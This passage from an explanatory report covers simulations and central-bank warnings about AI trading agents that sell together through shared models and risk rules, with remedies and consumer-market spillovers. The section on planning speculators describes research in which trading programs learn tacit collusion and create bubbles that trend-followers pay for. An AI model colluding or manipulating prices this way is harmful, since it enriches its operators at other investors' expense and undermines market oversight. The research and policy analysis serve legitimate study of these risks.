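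One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, so about two-thirds of pairs of clients would share a provider. The table applies the formula to a very large number of clients.

| Market for models | Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent investors |
|---|---|---|
| One provider for everyone | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Consumer chatbots | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Models that businesses buy | 0.38 | 2.7 |
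| A different provider for every client | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The last row gives the lower limit on correlated behaviour. Even with an unlimited choice of providers, millions of clients would act like 3.5 independent investors, because all the models have something in common.

These figures depend heavily on the 40 percent, for which Kohli gives no source. In other tests the client's part ranges from 20 to 90 percent, which would put the figure for consumer chatbots anywhere from 1.5 to 12 independent investors. Chatbot use is also only a rough guide to who will provide investment advice.

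### Forced selling

The agents share rules for limiting risk as well as views. Half of them keep each client's volatility (how much the portfolio's value fluctuates) below a limit. A client with 60 percent in stocks has a limit of 12 percent a year, and if the agent estimates that volatility has risen to 24 percent, it sells half of the client's stocks. Separately, 30 percent of the agents sell half of a client's stocks when the portfolio falls more than 15 percent below its peak. These rules protect each client, but the agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so many of them have to sell at the same time.

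Their sales lower the price, which can force more sales. If each 1 percent fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5 percent, an initial fall of 2 percent grows to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 percent. In general, if each 1 percent fall leads to a further fall of κ percent, the total fall is the initial fall divided by 1 − κ when κ is below 1, and the selling never stops when κ = 1.

Kohli's main simulations stayed far from that point because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before. Even in a harsher version, where the price moved in proportion to sales and every agent had risk rules, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6 percent larger. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents selling at the same time, and little from sales that trigger further sales.

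Kohli measures this damage as the five-day fall that agents' trading causes in the worst 1 percent of cases. The fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. The fast agents' extreme losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from automated advisers that had identical views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days.

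Ordinary volatility barely rose, from 19.5 percent a year without agents to 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market. A regulator that watched only volatility would therefore miss the problem.

To compare the simulation with known crises, Kohli replayed actual stock returns and added agents that managed 10 percent of the market.

| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Change with agents (percentage points) |
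|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 deeper |
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | 0.2 shallower |

Agents made the sudden crash of 2020 much worse. In the slow decline of 2008, they sold early, which lowered prices by as much as 6 percent along the way. But they bought back before the bottom, so the market's lowest point was slightly higher than it would have been without them.

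The 2020 figure is probably too high. Real prices already reflect the sales of everyone who panicked and of funds that target volatility. Kohli adds the agents' sales on top, but many of the agents' clients would otherwise have been among those sellers. The simulation also leaves out professional traders, who might buy what the agents sell or sell ahead of them.

Nobody has observed AI agents selling on this scale, since they don't manage enough money. The closest real events involved simpler programs. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell stocks as prices fell, and a few institutions made a large share of the sales. In August 2007, computer-driven funds with similar holdings sold together. These episodes are better evidence than any simulation is that shared rules can force simultaneous selling, but they can't show how large the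 effect would be with language models.

### Shared views and shared rules

In Kohli's simulation, market-wide losses were no larger, and possibly smaller, when all clients used a model from one provider than when they used models from many. An agent usually sells one stock to buy another, so a shared model crowds clients into the same few companies without making them leave the market.

This result depends on what the agents have opinions about. Each client's overall share of stocks stays close to a fixed target unless a risk rule cuts it, so the agents have little room to be optimistic or pessimistic about the whole market. Traders in the bubble experiments had only one asset to trade, so a shared opinion moved the entire market. Real agents could share such opinions too. Kohli cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models extrapolate recent returns about three times as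 strongly as people do when forecasting stock returns.

Kohli also tested what happens when agents do share a mistaken view of the whole market, by having some or all of them read the news too pessimistically for five days. An error that affected every provider lowered the market by about 1.2 percent, whatever the providers' market shares. An error at one provider lowered it by 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients, but by only 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent.

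### Varied models, slower selling and trading halts

Kohli compared remedies by rerunning the same simulated markets with one change at a time. The table shows each remedy's effect on extreme market-wide losses when agents manage 5 percent of the market, with 95 percent intervals.

| Remedy | Change in extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice | +6% (±3) |
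| Random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% (±10) |
| Different risk limits for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) |
| Five-day trades, different limits and the cap together | −63% (±4) |

The combination in the last row had no measurable cost to clients. It also reduced extreme losses by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions, but all 14 were variations on one market model.

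Using varied models, the most obvious response to a shared-model problem, did not reduce market-wide losses here. It still limits the harm when one provider makes a mistake. It would probably help more in a market where models formed shared opinions about stocks as a whole, but the common floor limits the benefit. Moving from today's chatbot market to a different provider for every client would reduce the standard deviation of the average view by only about a quarter, from 0.70σ to 0.54σ. Varied models can also make a market less predictable, as happened in the forecasting market with six different models.

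Spreading trades over several days works because buyers have time to return between sales. Clients in the simulation gained slightly because they paid less to trade, but all the agents slowed down together. In a real crash, an agent that sold over five days while others sold at once would get worse prices than they did. Firms are therefore unlikely to slow down unless a rule makes their competitors do the same.

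Giving clients different risk limits avoids some of this difficulty, because each client keeps a limit and no agent has to wait after reaching it. Whether this works better than slower trading depends on the kind of rule the agents follow. When all agents limited volatility, varying the limits reduced extreme losses by 65 percent, while slower trading reduced them by 19 percent. When all agents sold after losses, slower trading reduced extreme losses by 34 percent, while varying the thresholds had no clear effect. Clients who start with different amounts in stocks already reach a 15 percent loss at different times.

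Trading halts act much later. The American market stops trading once prices have fallen 7 percent in a day, and by then most of the agents in this simulation would already have sold. Kohli's cap is milder and limits how much agents can trade once their orders exceed a fifth of normal volume. The strictest version of the cap nearly matched the combined remedy, but it restricted trading on 54 percent of days. With slower trades and varied limits, the standard cap took effect on fewer than 1 percent of days.

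A halt also gives people time to find a fault, which helps when a model has misread the news. It helps less when agents are following their instructions correctly, because an agent given the same prices and instructions after the halt will probably place the same order. Agents that expect a halt may even sell sooner to avoid being unable to sell during it.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Agents can also move together because it is profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error. The simulated speculators came to earn more than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement or communication.

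Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank conference, describes two ways this happens. In the first, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence", some programs learn "price-trigger strategies", typically trading cautiously until a price movement suggests that a rival has stopped doing so. In the second, called "artificial stupidity", prices are very noisy and the programs abandon aggressive trading after misleading bad results. This resembles the mistake of the trial-and-error programs that left a sound mutual fund after a few defaults, but here it increased the programs' profits.

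The same three economists then gave the speculators the ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* adds investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against wrong prices but have limited resources. The informed speculators are few and large, and they can anticipate how a trade today will change prices later.

Suppose a share is worth 14. The speculators buy together and push the price to 17. Trend-followers see the rise and buy, which takes the price to 21, and the speculators sell to them near the top. The price then falls back towards 14, and the trend-followers bear the loss. The scheme also works in reverse, with speculators selling first and buying back from trend-followers who sold too low. According to Goldstein's slides, the programs learn to create such bubbles, coordinated selling ends them in crash-like reversals,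 and prices become more volatile.

The speculators are not herding, because they act on their own information and know that the price is wrong. Unlike the identical agents in single-model markets, they can also profit as a group, at the expense of the trend-followers.

The planning programs are a version of Q-learning, so the result doesn't show that language models would discover the same scheme. The more immediate worry is that such programs could use it against language models. Many of the agents in the bubble experiments followed trends, and copies of one model follow them in similar ways, so a large group of customers using the same model would be easy to predict. Instructions that discourage momentum trading would make the scheme less profitable, but a trading halt would only interrupt it.

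### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has moved from monitoring these risks towards discussing new rules. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He listed herding as a potential risk. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that its approach was "wait-and-see" and said it was running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

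In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She did not say this was already happening. According to an industry review she cited, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she said that could change quickly.

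The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to simulate markets of language model agents and see which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden suggested that such simulations could also test remedies, including agents whose goals take account of public policy and "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market.

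Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

In a speech on 11 November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to buy when others need to sell. Jakubowski (2026) reported the speech in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Simulations by Dou and colleagues support the concern about collusion, and Kohli's simulations support the concern about volatility. Two weeks after the speech, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and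 in groups. It also warned that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together.

AI advice could plausibly have the opposite effect. Hansen and Lee's agents herded less than finance professionals did. If millions of frightened investors consulted the same model in a crash and followed its advice to hold, their correlated behaviour would support prices. Professional investors might also limit any shared mistake. *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha* (Alsahli, 2026) argues that people who rely on the same chatbots "will be wrong together", and that fund managers who think independently could profit from this. Their trades would tend to push prices back towards value.

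But calm advice would not stop an agent whose risk rule requires it to sell. Fund managers may also be short of cash in a sudden crash, which is when the agents do most harm in Kohli's simulation. The Bank's concern about simultaneous selling is therefore better supported than its broader concern about herding, on which the experiments with language models have conflicting results.

What regulators measure also matters. In 240 simulated markets with different settings, Kohli used the first half of each run to predict extreme losses in the second. An index based on the agents' total trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent of the variation in these losses across markets not used to fit it. The concentration of AI providers explained none. Each firm could report only the sum of its clients' trades, with random noise added to protect privacy, so regulators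 would not need to see individual accounts. The index still needs a test on real trades, because Kohli derived it from the same model that produced the simulated markets.

### When agents buy other things

Agents may soon buy consumer goods and services as well as shares. Breeden notes that consumers and merchants have mostly used AI agents for recommendations, with people completing the purchase, but that companies are working to automate that step. A customer could then tell an agent to book a holiday or refill a fridge. Breeden's concerns about such purchases in the speech are mainly practical, such as how customers give consent and who pays for an agent's mistake. The market experiments suggest other concerns, though none of them tested ordinary shopping.

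Speculative bubbles can form only in markets for things that buyers can resell. An agent that restocks a fridge can't resell the milk at a profit, but an agent that reserves computing capacity might, if its contract allows resale. The supply of computing is hard to increase quickly, but over a longer period high prices encourage companies to build more data centres, which brings prices down. This resembles the negative feedback markets in which GPT-4 agents soon settled near the right price, although building a data centre takes much longer than one round of an experiment.

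Correlated demand, by contrast, can arise even when agents don't resell what they buy. Suppose 1,000 agents each use an average of 10 units of computing an hour, with a standard deviation of 5, and their provider wants enough capacity for total demand two standard deviations above average. If the agents' needs are independent, the provider must have about 10,300 units. If the correlation between each pair of agents is 0.3, it must have about 15,500. Either someone pays for the extra 5,200 units, which would sit idle most of the time, or there will be shortages when many agents need more computing than usual at once.

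Fear of a shortage could cause one. If agents expect others to buy early, each has a reason to buy even earlier, and the early orders use up the supply. This is the same coordination problem as a run on a fund.

Popularity is likely to matter more for shopping than for shares. The agents that recommended songs followed the recommendation counts partly because they knew little else about the songs, and a shopping agent comparing fifty similar kettles is in much the same position. Early sales could then determine which kettle sells best. Hotels are less exposed to this effect, because a popular hotel fills up and can raise its prices. Breeden also worries that AI firms and payment companies will create "walled gardens", in which agents can deal only with certain merchants. That would narrow the agents' choices and could make purchases within each garden more alike.

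The remedies for financial markets would also work differently. Many purchases can wait, so providers could spread demand by charging less for computing at night or by giving agents different times to place routine orders. Variety among models may help more than it did in Kohli's stock market, because a shared preference for one product directly concentrates demand on it. Trading halts are the hardest remedy to transfer, because a hospital whose agent orders medicine may not be able to wait for the market to reopen, while an investor can usually wait an hour to sell a share.
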